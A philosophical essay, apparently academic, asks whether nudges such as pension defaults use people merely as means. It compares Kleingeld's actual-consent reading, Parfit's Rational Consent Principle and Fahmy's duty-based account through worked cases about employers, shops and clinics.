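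The woman who means to stop watching videos at ten and carries on until one hasn't been hypnotised, but most nights she thinks she has good reason to stop and doesn't act on it. If she still thinks so while she keeps watching, the app fails Parmer's condition that her own view of her reasons should be able to interrupt the influence. But she would presumably put the phone down if the smoke alarm went off, whereas the driver would accept another fare even if his daughter were waiting for him at school. The stronger a reason has to be before it stops her, the more her case resembles the driver's. How often people use feeds against their own intentions is an empirical question.

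It also matters whether she can refuse at other times. She may be unable to resist the app at midnight but able to delete it at noon. Similarly, Nora can't resist a packet on the table in the evening, but in the morning she can ask her flatmate to hide it. The driver can't refuse at any time of day. A compulsive design comes close to his case when it also affects the hours when a person could otherwise decide to get rid of it.

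Some influences do affect those hours. A man who makes his partner doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his has weakened her ability to refuse him at noon as well as at midnight. Gorin retells a case of Alfred Mele's in which a dean has psychologists brainwash a lecturer named Beth into becoming highly industrious. Beth might approve of the change whenever asked, but her approval can't count as consent, because it comes from values the psychologists implanted in her.

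Exhaustion is usually temporary, but someone can time a request to exploit it. Michael Cholbi suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulators may wear down a person's resistance until she forms intentions that don't reflect her considered values. Suppose a salesman keeps a couple in a timeshare presentation for six hours, until they sign so that they can go home. They know what he is doing and could walk out, so by Korsgaard's standard refusal is unlikely but not impossible. But his plan depends on their being too tired to refuse, just as Ben's demand for a signed letter depends on workers giving up.

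A new father who orders a pushchair at three in the morning may be just as tired, but the shop isn't relying on his tiredness. If the law let all these buyers cancel within a week, the shop would lose very few sales, while the salesman might lose most of his.

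## What counts as actually consenting to be nudged?

The couple who sign for a timeshare after six hours have agreed to buy it, at least on paper. The possible consent reading requires only that they could have refused, while the actual consent reading requires that they genuinely agreed and that the salesman made the sale depend on their agreement. Most nudges do badly on the actual consent reading, because hardly anyone asks people for permission to nudge them.

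The simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Robert Nozick and T. M. Scanlon, is that using someone is mere use if she hasn't consented to it. A natural addition is that her consent is enough to keep it from being mere use. Suppose Clara enrols her workers in a pension plan by default, partly for their sake and partly for the fee it earns her. On this version, we only need to find out which workers agreed to earn her the fee.

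### Consent by luck

Kleingeld shows what is wrong with this by imagining a genocidal dictator who subjects members of the group she is exterminating to dangerous medical experiments. One victim is a utilitarian who thinks the benefits to medicine outweigh his own agony, and he genuinely consents. The dictator never cared whether anyone consented, and laughs with contempt when she hears that he did. If consent settled the matter, she would be merely using every victim except him, even though she treats him the same way as the others and for the same reason.

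On Kleingeld's own account, you use someone merely as a means if you use her for your ends without making this use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on her genuine actual consent. She must consent to being used in that way for that end. The dictator fails this test with every victim, because she would have gone ahead whatever they wanted.

The words "as a matter of moral principle" also rule out a dictator who takes only volunteers because it amuses her. The philosopher Claudia Blöser suggested the case of a dictator who takes only volunteers because she is confident she will find enough willing utilitarians. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, replies that this dictator also merely uses the volunteers, since she limits herself for convenience and not because she values them as ends in themselves.

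Similarly, suppose the law requires Ben, who runs his pension default only for the fee, to let workers opt out. He complies, but he would lock them in if he could. On Kleingeld's account, he merely uses even a worker who knows about the fee and is happy to stay. Kleingeld makes the same point about a slave owner who lets his slaves rest in the hottest part of the day. They get something they want, but whether they get it is solely up to him. Ben's workers are far better off than the slaves, but that is because of the law, not Ben.

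Kleingeld adds that an outward action is strictly wrong if one can perform it *only* by using someone merely as a means, as when a surgeon transplants the organs of an unsuspecting healthy man. An employer could offer a pension default with a disclosed fee on good principles, but he could hardly enrol workers in order to collect a secret fee without using them merely as means.

### The servant and the loan

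Kleingeld argues that Kant meant actual consent. The first piece of evidence is the order of Kant's sentences about the false promise. Kant first says that the lender does not share the borrower's end, and only then explains that the lender could not possibly share it. On Kleingeld's reading, the impossibility explains why consent is missing, but the test is whether the lender actually consents.

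Kant is more direct in other texts. According to a transcript of the lectures on natural law he gave while writing the *Groundwork*, he said that a servant under contract must be an end and not merely a means: "He must also will it." In the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, he holds that a loan requires both parties to declare their will. A servant can end his contract, but while it lasts his employer may use him as a means without wronging him.

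These examples also show that approving of a practice is different from consenting to be subject to it. A job seeker may approve of an employer's maxim of offering fair terms but take a better-paid job elsewhere. His approval doesn't entitle the employer to put him to work. Similarly, a worker who thinks employers should encourage saving hasn't yet agreed to let his own employer encourage him. Schmidt and Engelen count it in favour of nudges that citizens seem to accept them more readily than taxes or fines. But this acceptance is approval of a policy, which doesn't give anyone permission to nudge the people who approve of it.

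Kant's examples here concern labour and property, which people commonly exchange by contract. They support Kleingeld well when a default takes part of a worker's wages, but they are weaker evidence that a canteen needs its customers' consent before it moves the salad.

### When is consent genuine?

According to Kleingeld, a person must be mentally competent and mature enough to give genuine consent. She must also have the relevant information and understand it, including which end she will serve, how the other person plans to use her, and what this will require of her. Her consent is not genuine if it results from deceit, misinformation, misunderstanding or manipulation. So Clara has to tell her workers about the fee, because earning it is one of the ends they serve. Young children in a school canteen probably can't give genuine consent, so the most a school could get is their parents' permission.

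Desperation can undermine consent too. Blöser mentions people who buy overpriced water from a price gouger or agree to work in a sweatshop. Kleingeld argues that their consent isn't genuine, because the seller and the sweatshop owner deliberately take advantage of people with no viable alternative, though she admits this is debatable. An employer could likewise put a clause in his contracts allowing him to steer staff into a poor pension plan, knowing that applicants who need the job will sign anyway. Their signatures would be weak evidence of genuine consent. If the plan and the terms were good, he wouldn't be exploiting their need, and there would be less reason to doubt their consent.

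Kleingeld considers agents who are wrong about whether someone has consented. In one case, a researcher takes due care to obtain consent from her test subjects, but one subject's identical twin fools her by consenting in the subject's place. The researcher doesn't use that subject merely as a means. In another case, a researcher believes that her subjects have refused and experiments on them anyway. She uses them merely as a means, even if they had in fact agreed and someone kept the records from her.

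But an honest belief is no excuse if the agent is to blame for holding it. A man who ignores a woman's visible discomfort can't defend himself by saying he thought she wanted sex. This matters for written notices because Michaelsen's review suggests that readers often misunderstand them. If Clara knows that many of her workers misread her letters, she can't rely on their signatures until she has made the letter clearer or checked what they understood.

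### Silence, shopping and voting

Clara might say that her workers did consent, because any of them could have opted out and most didn't. Silence can sometimes express consent. If a colleague writes "I'll book the Italian place for Friday unless anyone objects" and you say nothing, you have agreed. But your silence counts as consent only because you saw the message, had time to answer, could easily have objected, and knew how she would interpret it. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent must always be explicit, so such tacit consent may be enough for her.

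A worker's silence about a pension default is much harder to interpret. Clara chose the default because people tend to stay where they start, whether or not they have thought about it. So she knows some workers will stay because they never read the form or never got round to opting out. She can't rely on inertia to keep them in the plan and also treat their staying as evidence that they agreed.

Clara could instead ask for explicit consent and enrol only the workers who say yes. That would solve the problem, but it would also remove the opt-out default, which was the nudge. *Options to Design More Ethical and Still Successful Default Nudges* suggests a related remedy, making everyone choose actively. Clara would then know what her workers had agreed to, though she might enrol fewer of them.

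Requiring explicit consent needn't rule out other nudges. A canteen manager could ask regular customers whether they mind having the food arranged to favour vegetables, and those who agree would still come to the salad first. But all the customers share one counter, so if one objects, the manager must either give up the arrangement or nudge that customer against their will. It is much easier to make a pension default depend on each person's consent, because an employer can give each worker a different form.

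People who walk into a shop know that the shopkeeper wants to sell them things and has arranged the goods accordingly. It is reasonable to say that they tacitly consent to an attractive display, at least if they could easily shop elsewhere. They probably don't consent to techniques they have never heard of, such as the £400 decoy on the wine list. By Kleingeld's standard, they must know how the shop plans to use them, and "somehow, for profit" is too vague. (Terms of service raise a similar question about online platforms.)

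Voting concerns a policy rather than a particular nudge. Nys and Engelen (2017), in *Judging Nudging*, argue that even manipulative nudges can be the legitimate outcome of democratic procedures. Kant gives this idea some support. According to Kleingeld, he came to hold that state coercion rests partly on whether "active" citizens (those entitled to vote) actually consent to the laws they live under.

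A citizen's vote is still hard to read as consent to a nudge. She votes for a whole programme, may never have heard that it includes nudging, and may have voted for the losing side. Many nudges also aren't laws, so an official can reword a letter without asking parliament. Schmidt and Engelen report a worry that partly privatising the British government's nudge unit has left a gap in democratic accountability. A vote may therefore make a nudge legitimate, but it rarely amounts to the personal consent that Kleingeld requires for using someone.

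Other kinds of policy-level consent are more promising. Suppose a worker agrees when he is hired that part of every future pay rise will go into his pension unless he says otherwise, and that his employer will earn a fee. Kleingeld doesn't settle whether consent to a general policy covers its specific applications. But this worker knows the end, the manner and the cost, which is all the information she requires for consent.

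### Agreeing to be manipulated

Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, thinks that people can consent even to manipulation. He describes a manipulator as someone who wants to control another person's beliefs and actions in an underhand way, and says that this normally violates the victim's autonomy. If the target consents, he may still be manipulated, but his autonomy is intact and the manipulation may not be wrong at all. Wilkinson himself was employed for eight years before he joined a pension scheme, and he would have been glad to be enrolled automatically with the option to leave.

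Wilkinson writes that people may agree "to, or with" a nudge. Agreeing *to* a nudge means permitting it, while agreeing *with* it means thinking it a good idea, which someone can do without having been asked for permission. Wilkinson's gladness about an opt-out scheme would have been agreement with it. On the actual consent reading, only permission counts. Wilkinson concedes that his exception leaves out everyone who didn't agree and every nudge that people don't notice.

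A person can give informed consent to being manipulated. Schmidt and Engelen point out that manipulation need not be secret, since a hypnotist can announce his intentions at the start of his act. A person can also consent without knowing every detail. Suppose Tom always goes to bed too late and pays a firm to set the clocks in his house fast, by an amount it won't tell him. The firm misleads him every evening and uses him as a source of income. Yet he knows what the trick is, what it is for and what it costs him, so his consent meets Kleingeld's conditions.

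Suppose Tom rings the firm at midnight and demands the correct time. If it refuses because he signed a contract in March, it is now deceiving a man who objects. But if it gives in every time, it will be no help on the nights he needs it most. The servants in Kant's example can end their contracts, so Tom must be able to end his. A sensible compromise is to let him cancel whenever he likes, with effect from the next morning. The firm would still be steering him against his present wishes for one night, but employees often have to work out a notice period, and we don't usually say their employer is merely using them during it.

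### Is the reading circular?

Consent obtained by manipulation doesn't count, so we need to know what manipulation is before we can say who has consented. The actual consent reading would therefore be circular if we defined manipulation as using someone merely as a means, or as influencing her without her genuine consent.

But some accounts define manipulation as trickery, pressure or hidden influence, without mentioning consent or mere use. With any of these, we can check whether Clara's letter manipulated a worker into signing before deciding whether he consented. The actual consent reading therefore depends on another theory, as medical ethics depends on an account of manipulation, but it isn't viciously circular.

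This dependence creates a problem, though, because every dispute about manipulation, such as the one over Parmer's surgeon, becomes a dispute about consent. A list of manipulative techniques wouldn't solve it, because the same technique can affect people in different ways. Wilkinson's water bill in New Zealand, for example, compares each household's use with the average family's. Some people may use less water just to conform, but when Wilkinson saw that his family's use was above average, he looked for a leak in the pipes and fixed it.

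Clara's original defence is viciously circular. She took her workers' staying in the plan as evidence that they consented to the default. But the default caused some of them to stay, so their staying can't justify it. Evidence of their consent has to come from something the default didn't influence, such as their answers to a question with no box already ticked.

Even that question has to be worded somehow, and the wording can affect the answer. Clara will probably get more agreement if she asks "Would you like help with saving?" than if she asks "May I take 5 per cent of your pay?" If every such influence invalidated consent, nobody could consent to anything, including surgery. A defender of the actual consent reading should say that only manipulation invalidates consent. Clara can then mention both the savings and the deduction, as a careful surgeon mentions both the benefits and the risks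 of an operation.

### The patient and the patch of shade

Some critics think the actual consent reading condemns too much. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency room with severe injuries. The physician judges that only an experimental treatment could save his life, so she uses him in a study of a new way to prevent blood loss. He has not consented, but it seems implausible that she uses him merely as a means.

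Kleingeld replies that the physician may presume that the patient consents to the treatment, unless something like a living will shows otherwise. This presumption doesn't cover the study. Researchers ordinarily ask the patient for consent to the study as soon as possible, and exclude his data if he refuses. Kleingeld draws the same distinction for the man who gives a collapsed jogger CPR to become famous. He may presume that the jogger wants to live, but not that she wants him to post pictures of her lying unconscious with his hands on her chest.

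This is a good reply if the physician can separate the treatment from the study. If the hospital can offer the treatment only to people in the study, she would have to presume consent to both, which still seems reasonable when the alternative is death. But presumed consent rests on a guess about what the patient wants, not on actual consent, so Kleingeld concedes a little to those who think that what someone *would* agree to can matter.

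The concession helps few nudgers. Wilkinson mentions lines painted on a road that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they slow down. Nobody can stop each driver before a dangerous bend to ask for permission, and it is fair to presume that drivers don't want to crash. Clara, however, could email her workers to ask for their consent. Kleingeld says that a man who moves other people's bodies around to suit his own interests, and happens to benefit them, should have asked first.

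According to the encyclopedia, Paul Formosa proposes three exceptions to the rule that using someone without their actual consent is mere use. They apply where a person isn't competent to consent, where she is rationally required to consent (perhaps to save her life), and where she is rationally forbidden to consent (perhaps to becoming a slave). The emergency patient falls under the first exception.

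The exception for people who are rationally required to consent is risky because, as Fahmy objects, it seems to authorise life-saving treatment for a conscious patient who refuses it. An employer who thought that everyone is rationally required to save for old age could then enrol even workers who had opted out. Kleingeld rejects this kind of reasoning because someone who tricks a person into giving to a good cause uses him merely as a means, even if he has a duty to give. A shop that adds a charity donation to every bill and hopes its customers won't notice comes close to tricking them in this way. Formosa could limit the exception to people whom nobody can ask, but then it would add little to the exception for people who can't consent.

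His exceptions also don't help with a more ordinary case, which the encyclopedia takes from G. A. Cohen. A woman has the light in her eyes, so she moves to where another person blocks it. She uses that person without their consent. The person is competent, and reason neither requires nor forbids them to agree. Yet it seems doubtful that she has to ask first.

One reply is to deny that she is using him. On Kaufmann's definition she may not be, if she is not interacting with the tall man, just as the helicopter pilot is not interacting with the walkers. Another reply is that, in Kant's texts, using another person's powers or property requires consent, and the man's shadow is neither. But this reply makes mere use depend on what belongs to whom, which is close to the view Fahmy defends.

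### When consent is not enough

In *Never Merely as a Means*, Fahmy argues that commentators have read too much into the false promise, which Kant offered as a single example. On her account, X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and in doing so violates a duty owed to Y. Some of these duties, such as the duty not to take someone's property, are consent-sensitive, meaning that Y can release X from them by consenting. Others are consent-insensitive, so X can violate them even if Y consents.

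The shade is an easy case for this account, because the woman on the train has no duty to keep out of it. The physician violates no duty to her patient by treating him, though she may owe him a say over his data. For nudges, we have to ask what the nudger owes the person. Clara may not deduct money from her workers' wages without their consent, unless the law or their contracts give her that authority. A canteen that makes more money on salads doesn't obviously owe its customers any particular order of dishes. This fits the common intuition that a hidden fee is a serious matter, unlike the placement of salads.

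But we need to know what people owe each other before we can apply the account. If we are unsure whether a surgeon has a duty to mention the less encouraging figure, we will also be unsure whether she merely uses her patient by leaving it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that accounts like this are only as clear as the moral notions they rely on. Fahmy accepts this dependence and compares mere use to wrongful coercion, which we also can't identify without knowing people's rights and obligations. Her account is more accurate than Kleingeld's about the shade, but it gives less guidance about the nudges people dispute.

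The two accounts also differ over steering that degrades a person who has agreed to it. Suppose an exercise app has an optional setting that insults users who miss a workout, telling them that they are worthless and that nobody could respect them. Maria has read some sample messages and understands the company earns money from her subscription. She turns the setting on because nothing else has got her out of bed.

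Fahmy holds that we can't release other people from their duty to respect us. She draws on the legal theorist Victor Tadros's proposal that if it would be wrong for you to do something to yourself for some purpose, your consent doesn't make it right for me to do it to you. Kant thinks we owe it to ourselves not to be servile, that is, not to disown our equal standing with others. If Maria disowns hers by accepting the messages, the company uses her merely as a means, even though she chose the setting freely.

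Kleingeld can also condemn the company, since she holds that nobody may ask another person to consent to degrading use. But she seems committed to calling this a different wrong from mere use, because Maria did consent. Fahmy objects that the company is wrongfully using Maria as an instrument, which is what the category of mere use is meant to cover. Kleingeld could answer that the company doesn't limit itself as a matter of moral principle, because no one who valued Maria as an end would have offered her the setting. That would make the case one of mere use, but the verdict would then depend mostly on respect for Maria and very little on her consent.

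It is less clear that every insult is degrading. On Fahmy's test, treatment is degrading if it harms a person's capacity for morality, which is the source of her dignity, or denies that she is everyone's equal. Maria isn't giving up any claim to respect if she laughs at the messages as she would at a comedian playing a drill sergeant, but she may be if she has begun to believe them. In both cases she has ticked the same box and the company sends her the same messages, so neither fact shows whether she is being degraded.

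## Is it enough that a person could rationally agree?

Many nudges that fail the actual consent reading do much better on the rational consent reading. If Anna's workers have good enough reason to be in the pension plan, it doesn't matter on that reading that she never asked them.

### Parfit's principle

This reading draws on Parfit's Rational Consent Principle, which forbids treating people in ways they could not rationally agree to. Parfit bases it on Kant's remark that the deceived lender cannot possibly agree to how he is treated. When someone says "I can't possibly agree to that", she usually means that she has decisive reasons to refuse, not that nobody gave her the chance to agree.

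Parfit considers two simpler principles and thinks both are clearly false. One forbids us to deny people a choice about how we treat them, and the other forbids treating people in any way that they do not or would not consent to. But you may marry the woman another man loves, or advise a publisher to reject his book, whether or not he consents. When an act affects several people, we also can't give each of them the final say.

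In Parfit's main example, you and a stranger named Black are trapped in slowly collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. If you each had a veto, the rescuers might have no permissible option. But you could rationally agree to lose your leg, since Black's death would be much worse, while Black could not rationally agree to die so that you can keep it. Saving Black is therefore the only option both of you could rationally accept.

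Parfit uses "could rationally" to mean what we could rationally choose if we knew all the relevant facts. If walnuts would kill you, you have a reason to avoid them even if you don't know you're allergic. He leaves out the person's own beliefs about whether the act is wrong, because the principle is meant to help us work that out.

Whether the rescue passes the test also depends on what counts as a reason. If you had reason only to satisfy your own desires or serve your own interests, you could not rationally give up your leg, and saving Black would be wrong under the principle. Parfit holds instead that our reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, including other people's well-being. On his view, we often have sufficient reason either to do what is best for ourselves or to do what is best overall, so both choices would be rational. Treatment passes the test if the person could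 rationally accept it, even if they could also rationally refuse.

The principle seems to allow Ben to collect a hidden fee for every worker in his pension plan. His workers don't know about the fee, but the test is whether they could rationally agree to it if they did. They seem to have sufficient reason to agree, since the plan is good and the fee costs them nothing.

Parfit offers his principle as a test of wrongness, not as a definition of mere use. He thinks we don't merely use people if we would never treat them in ways they couldn't rationally accept. But he also thinks someone who breaks the principle may not be merely using people, because they may keep to another moral limit, such as the bandits' rule of taking only half. The rational consent reading goes further than Parfit by making his principle the definition of mere use.

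### Ends she would not give up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related test, based on what Kant scholars call the hypothetical imperative. Under this principle, if you will an end, you must also will the necessary means in your power or give up the end. A man who intends to buy a house and also to give the deposit to his niece is irrational unless he drops one of the two plans.

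On this test, a person cannot share your end if she couldn't rationally pursue it alongside some end of her own that she would not give up even if she knew the likely effects of your success. If you use her for your end, you then treat her merely as a means. Your end here is what you aim to bring about directly, not what you hope to achieve by it later. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor plans to kill a healthy patient for his heart and lungs, but the patient wants to attend his daughter's wedding. If he wouldn't give that up even to save the people who need his organs, he cannot share the doctor's end.

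Parfit's principle might well imply the opposite. If the organs would save several people, the patient arguably has sufficient reason to give up his life for them, even though he is unwilling to. Unlike the other test, which is based on the patient's actual ends, Parfit's principle is based on what he has reason to want.

The two principles can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose a rich young man never thinks about old age and hardly notices what he earns. His employer puts him in a pension fund whose charges take most of his contributions. This may not frustrate any end he actually has, but he has decisive reason to refuse, so only Parfit's principle rules it out.

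The test based on the hypothetical imperative seems to give the wrong result for fair competition. Two tennis players may both want to be the top player of the year and be unwilling to give up that goal. Each then seems to use the other merely as a means by trying to win, even if both play fairly. Parfit's principle can avoid this result, because a player has good reason to accept the risk of losing a fair match.

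The test has a similar problem with sales. If a diner is determined to spend no more than £50, he can't share the restaurant owner's end of selling him a £90 bottle of wine. The test therefore implies that the owner is merely using him even if she recommends the bottle openly and he buys it, which is hard to believe.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein recommend only nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves", which suggests a test based on people's own ends. But *On the ethics of public nudging* (Schubert 2015) describes their policy as steering people towards the choices they would make if they were perfectly rational and fully informed, which seems closer to Parfit's view.

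A person *could* rationally choose an option that she *would* not actually choose. A worker may have sufficient reason to save 4 per cent of her pay and also sufficient reason to save 8 per cent, so Parfit's principle would allow either default. But if she would choose 4 per cent after thinking it over, a default of 8 per cent would not meet Thaler and Sunstein's standard, even though she could rationally accept it.

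People's judgments about whether a nudge made them better off may also depend on the nudge itself. Schubert argues that because people have limited attention and willpower, they construct their preferences partly from the context in which they choose. Suppose a worker would be glad of her pension if her employer enrolled her, but equally glad of her higher take-home pay if he didn't. Either policy would then make her better off as judged by herself, if we asked her afterwards.

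One remedy is to give less weight to approval that comes late. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* (2011), a summary of a chapter from Parfit's later book *On What Matters*, reports that Parfit gives present consent more weight than past consent, and past consent more weight than endorsement after the event. A worker's gratitude ten years later would then support an employer less than the worker's present or past consent would.

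Parfit's principle doesn't depend on her gratitude, because the facts about her pension give her reasons however she feels. But that means other people can know better than she does what she could rationally agree to. Parfit acknowledges that the principle may seem too paternalistic when an act affects only one person.

### The savings default in numbers

The verdict depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose 100 people join Anna's firm, which enrols them in its pension plan by default. After a year 90 are in the plan, whereas 50 would be if they had to sign up. The default has therefore changed what 40 of them do. Each of those 40 pays in £1,000 a year, and Anna adds £500 that they would otherwise not get.

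Participation has gone up by 40 percentage points, but long-run savings may rise much less. Suppose that of every 40 extra participants, 15 would have signed up within a few years anyway, and another 10 will withdraw everything when they change jobs. That leaves 15 who will retire with much more money because of the default. The other 25 gain a little, or perhaps nothing.

A small gain can be sufficient reason for a worker to agree if the plan doesn't require her to give up anything she has reason to care about. But small gains are much easier to outweigh than large ones. So an employer who defends a default by citing the participation rate will tend to overestimate how many workers have a strong reason to accept it.

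The default harms some workers. Rosa, one of the 40, owes money on a credit card at 20 per cent interest, while the pension fund grows by 5 per cent a year. She could use her £1,000 to pay off part of the debt instead. The table compares the value of one year's contribution with the debt it would have removed, ignoring tax.

| Years until she clears the card | Pension with Anna's £500 | Pension without it | Debt avoided by repaying |
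|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,575 | £1,050 | £1,200 |
| 3 | £1,736 | £1,158 | £1,728 |
| 5 | £1,914 | £1,276 | £2,488 |

If Rosa clears the card within three years, she does slightly better in the plan, thanks to Anna's contribution. If it takes her five years, each £1,000 she puts into the pension at the start leaves her £574 worse off. Without Anna's contribution, she would have done better to repay the debt from the first year. These comparisons assume she would otherwise have used the money for the debt. If she would have spent it on a holiday, the pension looks better.

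So if Rosa needs five years, she probably has decisive reason to refuse the contributions, although most of her colleagues have good reason to accept them. Anna might reply that Rosa only has to accept a default, which she can leave in a minute. But this reply is good only if Rosa is likely to leave, and Anna knows that defaults keep people in. So Anna has to ask whether Rosa could rationally agree to the likely result. Anna could avoid the problem by asking new workers about expensive debts and leaving those who have them out of the plan unless they choose to join.

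### What approval surveys can tell us

Defenders of nudging sometimes appeal to public opinion. Schubert mentions preliminary evidence that nudges may be more popular than most critics concede. Suppose 70 per cent of workers at Anna's firm say in a survey that they approve of the default.

This would not show that Rosa could rationally agree to it. Her colleagues may approve because they have no debts, which gives Rosa no reason to join. Rosa may even be one of the 70 per cent, if she thinks automatic enrolment is good for workers in general and hasn't looked at her own finances. On Parfit's principle we also have to ask what she could agree to if she knew all the relevant facts, and people who answer a survey may know very little about the plan.

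The survey doesn't give Anna anyone's actual consent either. The majority who approved of the policy didn't give her permission by doing so, and they cannot consent for those who disapproved.

A better survey would explain the terms and charges to each worker, then ask whether she would want the default for herself and why. If many workers mentioned debts, Anna would learn that her default is unsuitable for them. But the survey would only be evidence about their reasons, because a worker could be wrong about what she has reason to accept.

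### When the result is good enough

The main objection to the rational consent reading is that it permits too much, including secret steering, if the result is good. Parfit accepts this for some lies. In one of his cases, you ask me whether Grey committed a murder. He did, but unless I lie, you will believe he did and be unable to hide your belief from Grey, who will kill you to protect himself. Parfit says that I would be a "moral idiot" if I thought it wrong to lie merely because I couldn't get your consent first. If you could erase particular memories, you could give me permission and then forget the conversation.

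This reading may also permit us to act against a person's open refusal. In Parfit's footbridge case, a runaway train is heading for five people, and White is standing on a trapdoor above the track. We can save the five only by opening the trapdoor, so that White falls in front of the train and triggers its automatic brake. This will kill her. Parfit argues that White could rationally jump in front of the train to save the five, so she could rationally consent to our dropping her. The principle therefore permits us to kill her even if she refuses.

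Many people think it matters that we would be killing White as a means, and would allow us to divert the train into a tunnel where it would kill her as a side effect. Parfit replies that White herself has no reason to prefer dying as a side effect. If anything, it would be better for her to die as a means, since her death would at least do some good.

The principle may even *require* us to kill White, because it isn't clear that the five could rationally agree to our letting them die. Parfit admits that many of us would find this hard to believe. He claims only that if killing her is wrong, the Rational Consent Principle doesn't explain why.

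He suggests a weaker version of the principle, on which treating someone in a way she could not rationally accept counts strongly against an act but doesn't always make it wrong. He means it for cases where the principle seems to demand too much, such as giving up your child's leg to save a stranger's life. This version might remove the duty to kill White, but it doesn't protect her, because it only reduces the number of acts the principle counts as wrong.

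Kleingeld blames the footbridge verdict on Parfit's reading of Kant. She points out that Kant nowhere says we may kill, steal or make false promises if the victim could rationally consent, and that he condemns theft unconditionally. The words "cannot possibly" don't support Parfit's reading, because they don't specify what kind of impossibility Kant means.

Parfit has two textual arguments of his own. First, Kant's clearer examples are attacks on freedom and property, where the victims often know how someone is treating them. Second, Kant requires that other people be able to share our ends, and this requirement would be pointless if we only had to let them choose. These arguments are reasonable against O'Neill and Korsgaard but weak against Kleingeld. A robbery victim hasn't actually agreed to the robbery, even if he knows what is happening, and on Kleingeld's reading he would share the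 robber's end only if he had agreed.

Kleingeld has the stronger case in this dispute about Kant. But Parfit's principle could be true even if Kant never held it, so her later objection is more serious. It concerns Claudia Blöser's view that we don't merely use people who could rationally consent, for example because of their own moral duty, even if they actually object. On this view, it seems that you may take some of a rich miser's money and give it to people in need, because he has a duty to help them, but may not steal from a generous person who already spends her money on good causes. Kleingeld objects that stealing would then no longer be strictly wrong.

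An employer could use the same reasoning against workers who opt out of a pension plan. Suppose he re-enrolls them every January because he is convinced they ought to save. By that reasoning, their refusal doesn't seem to matter if they have sufficient reason to save.

Parfit partly anticipates this worry. He says that a rapist could not defend himself by claiming that his victim could have rationally consented, because she could not have rationally consented to sex *without* her actual consent. He therefore revises the principle to ask whether people could rationally have given irrevocable consent in advance. Before anaesthetics, a patient could rationally give such consent to surgery, knowing that pain would distort his judgment, but almost nobody could rationally give it to unwanted sex.

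The revision protects the workers much less. A worker who knows he is impulsive could rationally agree in advance to let his employer ignore him whenever he opts out. He could also rationally refuse, but the principle requires only that agreeing be rational. The employer can therefore override the worker's decision to opt out by citing an agreement that the worker could have made but didn't.

According to *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)*, Parfit adds a Rights Principle in *On What Matters*, which says that everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. A person's refusal counts only if she understands the facts well enough, and it may count for less if something has distorted her judgment. If control over one's wages is among these rights, the employer must let the workers leave, but then their actual refusal is what protects them. So even Parfit does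 not think it is always enough that a person could rationally agree.

### Does consent do any work?

White could rationally consent to die because her death would save five people. A critic may ask why we should mention her consent at all if saving the five is enough to justify the act. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) makes this objection. It discusses an imaginary act utilitarian who thinks we should always do whatever benefits people most, and also claims that everyone could rationally consent to those acts and no others. Parfit says this second claim would give us a *further* reason to do those acts.

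*The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* replies that Parfit risks counting the same reason twice. Rational consent may only be a sign that an act benefits people, just as a high thermometer reading is a sign of fever and not a second illness. To answer, Parfit would have to show that the possibility of rational consent helps make acts right, rather than merely following from whatever makes them right.

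Parfit has a good answer to a different objection, that we call consent rational only when we already think the act is right. He sets aside people's beliefs about right and wrong when he asks what they could rationally accept, and his verdict on the footbridge case conflicts with what many people believe. His consent principle is therefore not trivial, but its verdicts could still depend entirely on the benefits and harms at stake.

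The principle at least differs from adding up everyone's welfare, because it considers each person separately. Suppose we could either save Black's life or spare a vast number of people a mild headache. Someone who adds up welfare might decide that enough headaches outweigh one death. But each of the others could rationally accept a headache, while Black could not rationally accept dying to prevent the headaches. Similarly, a pension default might benefit workers overall even if it makes Rosa much worse off, but that overall benefit is not a sufficient reason for her to accept her loss if Anna could easily have left her out.

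This defence doesn't help when a nudge affects only one person. If her well-being is all that counts, asking whether she could rationally agree is much the same as asking whether the nudge is good for her. Her consent makes a difference only if some reason other than the result also counts.

### Reasons to want control

People seem to have such a reason, because they care about how others influence them as well as about the result. Parfit suggests that we might be happy to give a poor robber the money he steals, but still be unable to rationally consent to his tricking or forcing us into giving it. If this is right, secrecy can make it irrational to accept an influence even when we would welcome the result.

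Schubert gives a reason for wanting control that applies to nudges in particular. He thinks nudging mainly endangers people's agency, their ability to form their own identity over time, rather than their autonomy. If other people arrange life so conveniently that we never have to work out what we want, we may lose some of that ability. He also notes that policymakers have the same biases as everyone else, which is a practical reason to monitor them.

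But Schubert thinks some losses of control are unobjectionable. People sometimes "outsource" part of their self-government, or nudge themselves by rearranging the food in their own fridge. He argues that a public nudge doesn't treat people as mere means if we can reconstruct it as voluntary outsourcing of this kind. Much then depends on how strictly we limit such reconstructions, since we can easily imagine that someone has handed over a decision when she hasn't.

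A covert nudge with a large benefit is a good test of the limits of the appeal to control. Suppose George has had a heart attack and wants to take a daily pill but often forgets. His clinic gives him a packet designed so that a half-finished row looks untidy, which makes people want to take the next pill. The packet works only on patients who don't know about the design, and it saves the life of one patient in 50.

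George may dislike being steered in secret. But he has already decided to take the pills, so he loses very little control, and he gains a 2 per cent chance of avoiding death. He surely has sufficient reason to accept the packet. On the appeal to control, secrecy counts against a nudge, but a large enough benefit outweighs the secrecy.

Suppose George has decided to stop taking the pills because they leave him too tired to play with his grandchildren, but the packet keeps him taking them. His reason to want control is much stronger, because the clinic is now overriding his decision about how to live. If playing with his grandchildren is an end he won't give up, the clinic also fails the test based on the hypothetical imperative. Parfit's principle is less reliable here. Perhaps a 2 per cent chance of survival isn't sufficient reason to accept the tiredness, but 20 per cent might be, and then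 the principle would allow the clinic to steer him secretly against his own decision. If George should have a veto however large the benefit, we need something like the Rights Principle.

The appeal to control is stronger when the secrecy is unnecessary. Suppose the clinic could ask every patient, "We design our packets to help people keep taking their pills, but we can't tell you how without spoiling it. Is that all right?" If the packets still worked just as well, George would get the same benefit and keep more control, so he would have decisive reason to prefer being asked first.

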